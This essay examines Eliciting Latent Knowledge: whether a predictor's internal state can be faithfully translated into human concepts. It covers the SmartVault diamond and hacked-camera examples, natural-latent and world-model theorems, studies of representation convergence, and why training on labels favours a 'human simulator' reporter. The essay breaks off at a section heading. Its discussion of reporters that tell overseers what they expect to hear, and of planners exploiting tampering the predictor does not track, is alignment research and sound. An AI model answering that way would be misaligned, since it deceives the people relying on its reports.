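The forecasts would rarely agree so completely. A real cat wakes up, jumps off the sofa and comes when someone opens a tin, but a looped recording doesn't. An accurate predictor's state would leave out the tampering only if the tampering reproduced everything a real cat might go on to do, with the right probabilities, and responded correctly to anything the owner might try.

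So the claim holds when tampering changes what the sensors would show under some plan, within the period the predictor forecasts, and the predictor is accurate enough to get that difference right. Most crude tampering probably meets these conditions. They are less likely to hold as the deception gets better, which is also when the owner most needs the reporter.

### Existence by definition

One reply is that none of this threatens the project, because the problem concerns only what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues aim for a trained system that never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. If the predictor's state supports no better answer than "90%", a reporter that outputs "90%" has succeeded. On this reading, the answer to any question within the problem's scope is already in the predictor, so a function that extracts it must exist.

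The reply is correct but limited, because it makes the existence of a faithful translation depend on what the predictor "knows", and there are only informal signs of knowing. If "the predictor knows whether the diamond is real" just means that some function of its state gives the answer, the existence claim is trivially true.

Those signs do show something more, because they include an internal feature that reliably tracks the fact and helps the model predict. That feature gives a function that is right most of the time, but not a single map that is right in every situation where people want to use it.

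A predictor might track the diamond by following its position from moment to moment, or by modelling what the insurance company has on file. Both features are reliable and useful, but they differ if someone steals the diamond and nobody tells the insurer. A predictor could rely on one feature in some situations and the other elsewhere. As long as the state determines the answer each time, a combination of different functions for different situations still counts as a translator, though it may be a long one.

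Christiano and colleagues also argue that they don't need a general answer yet. They look for cases in which a proposed training strategy clearly fails, and they can choose cases where it is clear what a faithful translator would do. If all of those were solved, they would move on to cases where it isn't clear. This is reasonable for refuting proposals, since one clear failure is enough. But showing that a strategy always works requires knowing that a faithful translator exists in every case the strategy has to handle.

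The remaining worry is that the owner wants to know about the diamond, not the predictor. *The Pointers Problem* makes a similar point about an AI that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds. If a genocide is happening in one world but the pictures don't show it, the person will rank that world about as highly as one without a genocide, although they would much prefer the second. A predictor of the pictures need not represent the genocide either, and if it doesn't, it has no knowledge of the genocide to elicit.

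Merged states create a related danger once a planner is involved. The 90% figure held for the 1,000 nights in the example. A planner that tries more ambitious plans may reach the same state in new ways, and perhaps nine out of ten of those plans swap the diamond. The predictor doesn't distinguish these plans from the rest, so the planner isn't selecting for swaps. But if it picks at random among plans that score equally well, it will choose a swap nine times out of ten, while the reporter still gives a 90% probability that the diamond is real.

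It would help to change what the predictor has to predict, with longer forecasts, more sensors or frequent checks by a jeweller, so that it can't predict accurately without distinguishing a real diamond from a fake. No improvement in reading the predictor's state would fix this problem.

### Questions about nothing in the model

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that is most probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. For the merged diamonds, this definition gives an answer if the agent's model contains the question. If the model gives the real diamond a 90% probability, the honest answer is "real" on all 1,000 nights, and it is wrong on 100 of them.

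The definition applies only if the agent's model contains the variable in question, which the paper guarantees by assuming shared variables. As a limitation, the paper leaves open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model. In that case the agent has no probability to report, so the definition does not apply.

Christiano and colleagues' treatment of miasma suggests looking for the nearest real thing that plays the same role, but sometimes there is none. A reporter could then fill the gap from the human's own model and say what a person would conclude from the footage, as the human simulator does. This answer would even meet Christiano and colleagues' standard, because the predictor has no better one. But the owner couldn't tell whether a "yes" rested on the predictor's conclusions or only repeated what the owner already thought.

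When the predictor lacks a concept that a question uses, the more useful response is that the model doesn't determine the answer. That response gives the owner a reason to reject the plan or install another sensor. Training a reporter to respond this way only in these cases is hard, because the people who write the labels don't know which of their concepts the predictor lacks.

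## Theorems on when two models' variables can be matched

Since the owner doesn't know which human concepts the predictor lacks, a test that applies to the concepts themselves would help. If a concept passed, every sufficiently good predictor would have to contain enough information to apply it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem of this kind, which is probably the strongest formal support for the idea that two very different models can be translated into each other.

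### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, which we can think of as a human and a predictor, learn models of the same environment. The data have at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as footage from two cameras. The human's model explains the data with a latent variable Λ, and the predictor's model explains them with a latent variable Λ′. Either variable may combine many simpler ones.

A latent mediates between the two parts if they are independent given its value:

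P(X₁, X₂ | Λ′) = P(X₁ | Λ′) P(X₂ | Λ′).

Someone who already knows Λ′ learns nothing more about one part by seeing the other. Model builders usually aim for this, because any remaining dependence is something the model does not explain.

A latent is redundant if each part of the data is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant over small patches of a photograph, because any one patch is enough to tell the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable a natural latent if it is redundant in this way and the parts are also independent given its value. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are independent given the temperature.

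The main theorem says that if Λ′ mediates and Λ is redundant, then Λ is a function of Λ′. It also has an approximate version. Let ε_med be the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that remains given Λ′, and let ε_red be the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Then

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

This holds because Λ can be computed twice, once from each part of the data. The two parts are independent given Λ′, apart from an error of ε_med, and each computation adds an error of at most ε_red. The two copies of Λ are therefore independent given Λ′, up to the sum of these errors. But both are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So once Λ′ is fixed, almost no uncertainty about Λ can remain.

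*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the theory, leaves open whether low remaining uncertainty implies that some function of Λ′ usually gives the right value of Λ. It does if Λ has finitely many values, because a standard inequality shows that the best guess of Λ from Λ′ is wrong with probability at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A second theorem shows that the test can't be weakened without knowing more about the predictor. Suppose both latents mediate and both agents assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Then the human can be sure that Λ is a function of Λ′, whatever mediating latent the predictor uses, if and only if Λ is redundant. The "only if" part holds because the predictor could use X₁ itself as its latent. X₁ mediates, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. So for the guarantee to hold, Λ must be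 a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, a function of X₂.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She starts out thinking every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. No finite number of flips gives the exact bias, but either batch will nearly always show which side the coin favours.

Let Λ be the side that comes up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines Λ exactly. The second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly because of coins that are very close to fair. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates perfectly between the batches. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines Λ to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately improves this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The best guess of Λ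 from the bias is then wrong at most about 3% of the time.

The same bound holds for any other latent that makes the two batches independent. A predictor might have no variable for the coin's bias and instead represent the coin's shape and how Carol flips it. If these account for all the dependence between the batches, they must also nearly determine which side the coin favours.

The redundancy error grows when Λ records the frequency of heads more finely. If Λ records which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the frequency, the two batches can give different values near nine boundaries instead of one, and the error rises to roughly 0.4 bits.

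Like the result about causal states, the theorem puts no limit on how complicated the function can be. Working out the favoured side from the shape of the metal might take a lot of physics.

### A theft that leaves no repeated trace

Let Λ be whether someone has stolen the diamond, and let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras in the vault. The theorem applies to a human concept only if the concept is redundant and the predictor's latents mediate. An ordinary theft easily meets the redundancy condition because each camera shows an empty pedestal. Any predictor whose latents explain why the two cameras agree must then represent enough to determine that the diamond is gone.

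Suppose instead that the thief leaves a convincing fake and the only sign of the swap is a scratch visible to the first camera. The swap can be detected from X₁ but not from X₂, so redundancy fails. A latent equal to X₂ would still mediate between X₁ and X₂, but it would contain no information about the scratch. A real predictor may well represent the scratch, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it does.

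If the theft leaves no trace, no single camera reduces the original uncertainty about Λ. The theorem then guarantees only that the uncertainty given Λ′ is at most twice the original uncertainty (plus ε_med), which is true of any Λ′.

The hacked camera fails the test in a similar way, because the footage shows the same cat with or without the hack. Only the cat on the screen repeats from frame to frame, so "there is a cat on the screen" passes but "there is a cat in the room" does not.

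This holds beyond these examples. If Λ is redundant in the human's own model, then someone who reasons perfectly within that model can work out Λ from the observations, so the human simulator would also give the right answer. The exact theorem therefore guarantees a translation only for questions on which the faithful translator and the human simulator agree. That translation could still be useful, because real people don't reason perfectly and can't watch all the footage.

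Allowing approximation weakens the guarantee for rare events, because the errors are averages. If thefts happen on one night in 1,000, the total uncertainty about theft is only about 0.011 bits. Even an error of 0.058 bits, as in the coin example, would therefore allow a predictor whose latents contain no information about thefts.

### Agents that almost agree

The translation theorem also assumes that the two agents assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other observations. This assumption is a reasonable idealisation for many everyday objects. It fails for the hacked camera because, after the memory reads, the predictor expects footage of a cat and the human doesn't.

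Approximate agreement between two agents' forecasts does not guarantee that their variables can be matched. Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, using a channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. The other agent reverses these probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their forecasts is about 50 bits in either direction, so about 50 bits of evidence would turn one agent's view into the other's.

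For the agent who expects a copy, the million-bit input is very nearly a natural latent. The agent who expects noise has almost nothing to explain, so an empty latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. The latents therefore differ far more than the forecasts do, and a larger channel can make the gap between the latents arbitrarily large.

Some readers of the post doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep two hypotheses about the channel, each with its own latents, rather than look for one set that covers both.

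The post also offers a partial repair by building each latent through resampling each part of the data given the rest. The resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A general version of this bound gets weaker as the number of variables grows. A follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, proves that latents that remain natural when the weights in a mixture change are also natural for each distribution in the mixture.

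These repairs are most promising when the human and the predictor share their main hypotheses but assign them different probabilities. They help less when the human has no hypothesis connecting the memory reads to the camera.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is part of a research programme on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts because the structure of the environment favours them. If the hypothesis is true, people could expect an AI to share most human concepts even without a proof for each one.

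The theorem gives the hypothesis some support. A natural latent is a function of every other mediator, so it is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between the parts. Storing it would therefore help a system that predicts one part from another through a narrow channel. A natural latent also contains all the information that is redundant across the parts, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. Wentworth and Lorell present both points as intuitions about what optimised systems will tend to do. The theorem doesn't require a large network to store only the smallest mediator, and the network could keep extra information, as the predictor in the vault example could about the van.

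Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the parts of the data are independent given some quantity that each part determines, and Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. Critics also worry that the world contains endless natural latents, most of no interest to anyone, so two agents might attend to different ones. The usual reply is that some latents are natural over much larger regions of the world than others, but this doesn't guarantee that the important ones stand out.

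An older version of the theory used a weaker redundancy condition, which required only that X₂ add no information about the latent once X₁ is known, and vice versa. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which states that whenever a latent meets the weaker conditions, some latent meets the stronger ones with a comparable error. One step turned out to be invalid, and they published a new proof a year later.

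The weaker condition allows a latent to include pure noise, and a theft that leaves no trace in the data is indistinguishable from noise. So it doesn't solve the problem of the hidden theft, and the stronger conditions exclude the theft along with other noise.

The post *Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which has much the same goal. The theory gives conditions under which different agents should choose the same latent variables.

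One can also try to derive convergence from how networks learn. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. The networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps on samples of data. Two such networks end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation, even if their sizes and training data differ. Most solutions with equally low error don't have this property, so the convergence comes from the training method and not just from predicting well. The proof also suggests at least six ways the convergence can fail, and it doesn't show that networks match people.

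### What an agent must have learned to be competent

Other theorems show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do. The best-known early example, Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970, is often cited as showing that every good controller contains a model of the system it controls. Later authors object that it shows much less, because the "model" can be a constant function that responds to every state in the same way.

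Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more substantial result about an agent that makes a single decision. The environment is described by a causal Bayes net, whose arrows also represent the effects of intervening on a variable. The decision doesn't affect any environment variable that matters to the agent's utility, and the best decision depends on how those variables are distributed. A local intervention changes a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on other variables. The agent must choose well after every local intervention and every random mixture of them, and it knows which intervention or mixture applies.

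For almost all environments of this kind, the agent's optimal decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence its utility. If the agent's utility is at most δ below the optimum, one can still recover an approximate model from its decisions. For small δ, the error in the probabilities grows linearly with δ, though the recovered model may miss weak causal links.

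The proof looks for mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an agent must decide whether to call the police. Calling scores 1 if the diamond has gone and −1 if it hasn't, and not calling scores 0. We want to find p, the probability that the diamond goes if someone forces the door. We tell the agent that with probability q someone has forced the door, and that otherwise someone has made sure that the diamond stays where it is. Calling is then worth

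q(2p − 1) − (1 − q).

If the agent starts to call when q reaches 0.625, this expression must be zero there. We can therefore infer from the agent's choices that p = 0.8, even though the agent never stated this probability.

But we could do this only because we already had a variable for whether the diamond is gone, could intervene on it and knew how it affected the utility. Richens and Everitt's proof takes the set of environment variables and the utility function as known. They also exclude changes to the set of variables from the shifts the agent must handle. So the theorem shows that a robust agent has learned how certain variables are related, but not that it would divide the world into those variables itself.

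In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that the agent can pursue many goals, instead of assuming that it is robust. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent fully observes. The agent can reach any state from any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

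Let P be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method finds P̂ by offering the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows, at least roughly, which way is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices determine the probability.

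With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound for a transition with probability 0.8 is about 0.06. For a transition with probability 0.001 it is about 0.005, five times the probability. Such an agent need not have learned that the rare transition can happen. Richens and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that an agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have learned any of the probabilities.

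They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The assumption seems stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models in this way from agents that know more than humans do, and use the models to check that the agents are safe. The method's assumptions would remove most of the SmartVault problem. The extracted model is a table of probabilities for moving between states that the researcher has listed in advance, so it is already in the researcher's vocabulary. The agent also observes the state fully, so there are no hidden facts to ask about.

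The paper explicitly aims to recover the environment's true dynamics, not the model the agent uses, and makes no deeper claim about what the agent knows. If we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, but still describes it in terms of the listed states.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Behaviour may still leave much undetermined. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides an agent and derives bounds on what can be predicted about its actions in new environments from its past behaviour alone.

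The Richens results give some support to the claim that a translation exists. If an agent reliably achieves varied, long-term goals stated in human terms, its policy must contain a good model in those terms, however strange its internal variables are. This argument doesn't rely on any intuition about two models corresponding to the same reality. An agent that reliably kept the real diamond safe under every kind of interference would probably have to distinguish it from a fake. But if the fake is perfect, nobody can check whether the agent has this ability.

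## How far the concepts of trained networks match human ones

Theorems about ideal predictors and agents don't establish which variables real networks learn. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues guessed that language models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to find. But they also thought it possible that the models reason partly in alien ways that "may not have short explanations", and that models will become harder to understand as they surpass people.

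Most experiments since then have tested whether the variables are unfamiliar, and fewer have tested how long a translation into familiar terms would have to be.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. If this is true, a capable predictor's variables are less arbitrary than they would be in the worst case.

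A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, which we can treat as a point in a many-dimensional space. The axes of two networks' spaces don't correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each space. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. More capable language models scored higher.

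Even so, the overlap is modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models, which means the two lists shared between one and two items out of ten on average. By chance they would share about a tenth of an item.

Other measures of similarity can make networks look more alike than they are. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the CKA score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of items, so wide networks look alike even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises the scores of deeper networks by chance because they have more pairs to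 choose from.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recomputed the whole score each time, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the excess over the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

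Koepke and colleagues doubt that vision and language models converge in detail even on which items are nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an image's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photo of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photo's caption with another that names the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as their collections grew.

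As the collection grew, agreement between vision and language models did hold steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. So the two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but much less on finer resemblances. Longer captions increased agreement, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

One of the paper's results doesn't fit this view well. The researchers compared how models rank the distances between items in a set of labelled photographs, using agreement between vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of that ceiling within single categories but only 51–58% across the whole set.

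The link with capability is also weaker than it looked. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the original trend does not continue in recent models when capability is measured with reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continues on the tests of language prediction and common sense that Huh and colleagues used.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the latest reply, argues that these studies disagree because they test for different strengths of agreement. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but they can agree on every neighbour and still differ on distances. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they compared fixed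 layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they say that global convergence "remains open".

They attribute the collapse in large collections at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours out of millions lie much closer than ten out of a thousand. Scale can't be the whole explanation, since pairs of models of the same kind showed no such collapse under the same increase in scale.

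*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a kind of global agreement based on the shortest tree of links that joins all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by a vision model's tree and a language model's tree connect nearest neighbours.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that networks converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge on. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found convergence mainly in the layers that process the input. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 against 0.612, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared architecture.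 *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar representations may reflect shared spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

Even perfect agreement between networks would not help the SmartVault's owner much. Photographs of a real diamond and a good fake lie close together in any space built from photographs, so two networks could agree on every photograph's nearest neighbours while neither distinguishes the real diamond from the fake.

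### Translation without a dictionary

Stronger evidence of shared structure comes from text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that similar passages get similar lists. Two models' embeddings of the same passage normally look unrelated. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between two models' embeddings using different texts for each model, so it never saw both embeddings of the same text.

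The translated embeddings pointed in nearly the right direction, even between models that differed in architecture, size and training data. Someone with only a database of embeddings could use the method to work out what kind of documents they came from and infer some of the documents' attributes.

With no matched pairs, the translator can rely only on the shapes of the two clouds of points, so those shapes must be similar. This result goes beyond neighbour overlap because it produces a usable map. The map may also be simple. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns the spaces with linear transformations, each of which is a table of numbers. A table that maps between two spaces of 768 dimensions has about 590,000 entries, which is small compared with a modern network.

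These conditions are favourable, though, because both models learned from human writing and do the same job, whereas the SmartVault's predictor learns from footage and action sequences. Koepke and colleagues think that results of this kind come from restricted settings and do not carry over to realistic collections of images and text.

Matching by shape also has the weakness of de Blanc's method, which could map a stable fake to the real thing because the two behaved alike. If one model has a region for hacked cameras that show cats and the other doesn't, the translator still has to send those points somewhere, and the region for real cats may well be the best fit.

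### Chess concepts that people lacked

Game-playing systems offer a harder test because they need not learn from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found that regression on the network's internal activity could accurately predict many human chess concepts. Learning the game itself therefore seems to lead to these concepts.

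AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so it may have concepts people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Schut and colleagues started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a direction in the network's activity along which the chosen continuation scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. They favoured sparse directions, which involve few of the network's units.

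This produced many candidates, some already known to people or useful in only one position. To filter them, the researchers checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

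The next filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed its direction better than patterns from human games did. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

The grandmasters attempted puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterward. Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

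In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoked a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later justified a queen sacrifice. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, and Schut and colleagues say many of the concepts they found use familiar ideas in ways that go against usual human principles.

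The experiment shows that people can probably learn some concepts that only the machine had. But it was small and had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that the lesson may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. They also acknowledge that it is not always clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common, so a grandmaster could learn to find the moves without being able to describe the concept.

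Conclusions about the rest of the network are harder to draw. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another AI had already learned from a few examples, so their success is little evidence about the candidates that failed this test. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how alien AlphaZero is either, because a candidate could also fail if it was useless outside one position. The search considered only sparse directions, so it could easily miss the messy variables that worry Christiano and colleagues most.

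Another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), did find signs of drift away from human concepts in a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. For a yes-or-no concept present in half of the positions, 50% is no better than guessing. The deeper layers may discard these concepts or encode them in a form that is harder to read.

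### Orbits without Newton

A network can also predict extremely well without organising its knowledge as scientists do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its forecasts for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by training it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, a simple function of the two masses and the distance between them. If the network already worked with these quantities, it should have needed few examples, but its answers for our solar system were poor.

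The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fit its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one sample, the force depended on one of the masses but not on the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

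The choice of question may explain part of the failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on that mass. A network can therefore forecast the path well without keeping track of the mass. This doesn't explain why the network handled distance so badly, since the positions of the planet and the sun are in every sequence.

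Vafa and colleagues assigned each possible board in the game Othello a 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) scored about the same whether it had first learned to predict Othello moves (0.703) or not (0.708). Some other architectures benefited from learning the game first. A simple recurrent network, for example, improved from 0.228 to 0.632.

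The networks tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves. This resembles the predictor that merges a real diamond with a fake because it makes the same next forecast for both. But here the merging is only a tendency in how the network generalises, and the information about the board may still be present in the network.

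The orbit result has the same limitation. The test shows what a network learns easily from a little extra training. It doesn't rule out a function of the network's state that gives the force, and the positions in the input contain much of what such a function would need. The result also depends on the network's design. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

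### What remains unexplained

One could try to settle how far a network's concepts match human ones by explaining everything the network does. This was long an ambition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each state of a network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers then try to work out what each direction, or feature, means.

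The part of the network's activity that the sum fails to reproduce remains unexplained, and its size doesn't reliably show how important it is. A method could reproduce 99% of the variation and still miss a rare fact. For example, remembering the replica firm's van barely improved the predictor's forecasts, so an account that left out the van would look almost complete. A feature the method does find may also have no clear meaning to people.

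*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to work that it can test on concrete safety tasks. Another approach is to train a model to put its own internal activity into words, as Anthropic has done with its model Claude.

The change at Google DeepMind is at most weak support for the 2021 guess, because alien concepts are only one possible reason for it. A network built entirely from familiar concepts might still be too large to explain in full, or the available tools may be designed to find the wrong kind of structure. A reporter also doesn't need a complete account, since it only has to answer the questions people ask.

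### Existence and simplicity

The embedding results show that short maps can connect some models to each other, but similar geometry does not show that a given human concept has a short translation. An exact copy of a trained network has all the same neighbours and distances as the original, so translating between the two is trivial. But copying the network makes it no easier to tell from either one's state whether the diamond is real.

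Different geometry doesn't rule out a short translation either. Suppose one number in a network's state records whether there is a cat in the room, and a hundred much larger numbers record details of the lighting. The lighting would then determine which states are neighbours, so the network could share few neighbours with a model that ignores lighting. A translator would still need only the one number to tell whether there is a cat.

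A translator almost certainly exists for chess networks, because they receive the whole position as input, so some function of their early layers gives any human concept that the position determines. The experiments are more informative about how simple that function is. The regressions on AlphaZero suggest that it is fairly simple for many familiar concepts, while results from the grandmaster-level network suggest that simple methods work less well in deeper layers.

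The orbit study gives the clearest reason to expect a long translation. If a network uses different rules of thumb in different situations, a translator may need a separate piece for each. But Vafa and colleagues didn't measure how long the shortest translation would be. They also didn't measure whether that length grows as networks become more capable, which the 2021 argument depends on.

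## Why labelled answers do not single out the faithful translator

Even if a faithful translator exists and isn't very long, training still has to pick it out from the other reporters that fit the same labels, including the human simulator.

When people label a case correctly, both reporters' answers match the label. The loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, depends only on the answers, so both reporters have the same loss.

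### Correct labels and predictable mistakes

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people label 10,000 cases and get every one right, and that both reporters always give the right answer a probability of 0.999. Under the logarithmic score, a reporter that gave the label a probability p loses log₂(1/p) bits. Over the whole set, each reporter loses

10,000 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 14.4 bits.

With a million correct labels, each would lose about 1,440 bits, and the difference between them would still be zero.

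Now suppose that in ten of the 10,000 cases a thief taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens, and the labeller wrongly answered that the diamond was there. The human simulator predicts this mistake and gives the label a probability of 0.999. The faithful translator gives it 0.001. The human simulator therefore comes out ahead by

10 × log₂(0.999/0.001) ≈ 100 bits.

Only predictable mistakes have this effect. Random slips by the labeller penalise both reporters equally, because the human simulator can't predict them either.

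Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a single wrong label as enough to rule out the rule "tell the truth" and leave "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth". That would follow if training required a perfect fit, but a regulariser that favours simpler rules can outweigh a few errors. If each error is penalised as much as ten extra bits of description length, a translator 1,000 bits shorter than the human simulator could disagree with about 100 labels before training favoured the simulator. The translator may not be shorter, however.

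Adding more labels of the same quality hurts the translator. If a fraction e of n labels are predictable mistakes, the translator's penalty is about 10en bits, which grows with n, while its advantage in simplicity stays fixed.

Differences in wording can matter even more than mistakes. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, an earlier post by Christiano, pointed out that many strings of text can be correct answers to a question, and that the AI has to produce the one the labeller would have used. Suppose the labeller has two equally good ways to say "yes" and chooses between them by some habit. A translator that gives each a probability of one half loses one bit on every label, or 10,000 bits in all, a hundred times the loss from the ten mistakes. If it learned the habit, it would contain part of a model of the labeller.

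Christiano's post calls the general version of the problem the "instrumental policy", a policy that gives whatever answers get a low loss. Changing the loss changes its answers, but doesn't make it honest where people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

### How few mistakes would be few enough

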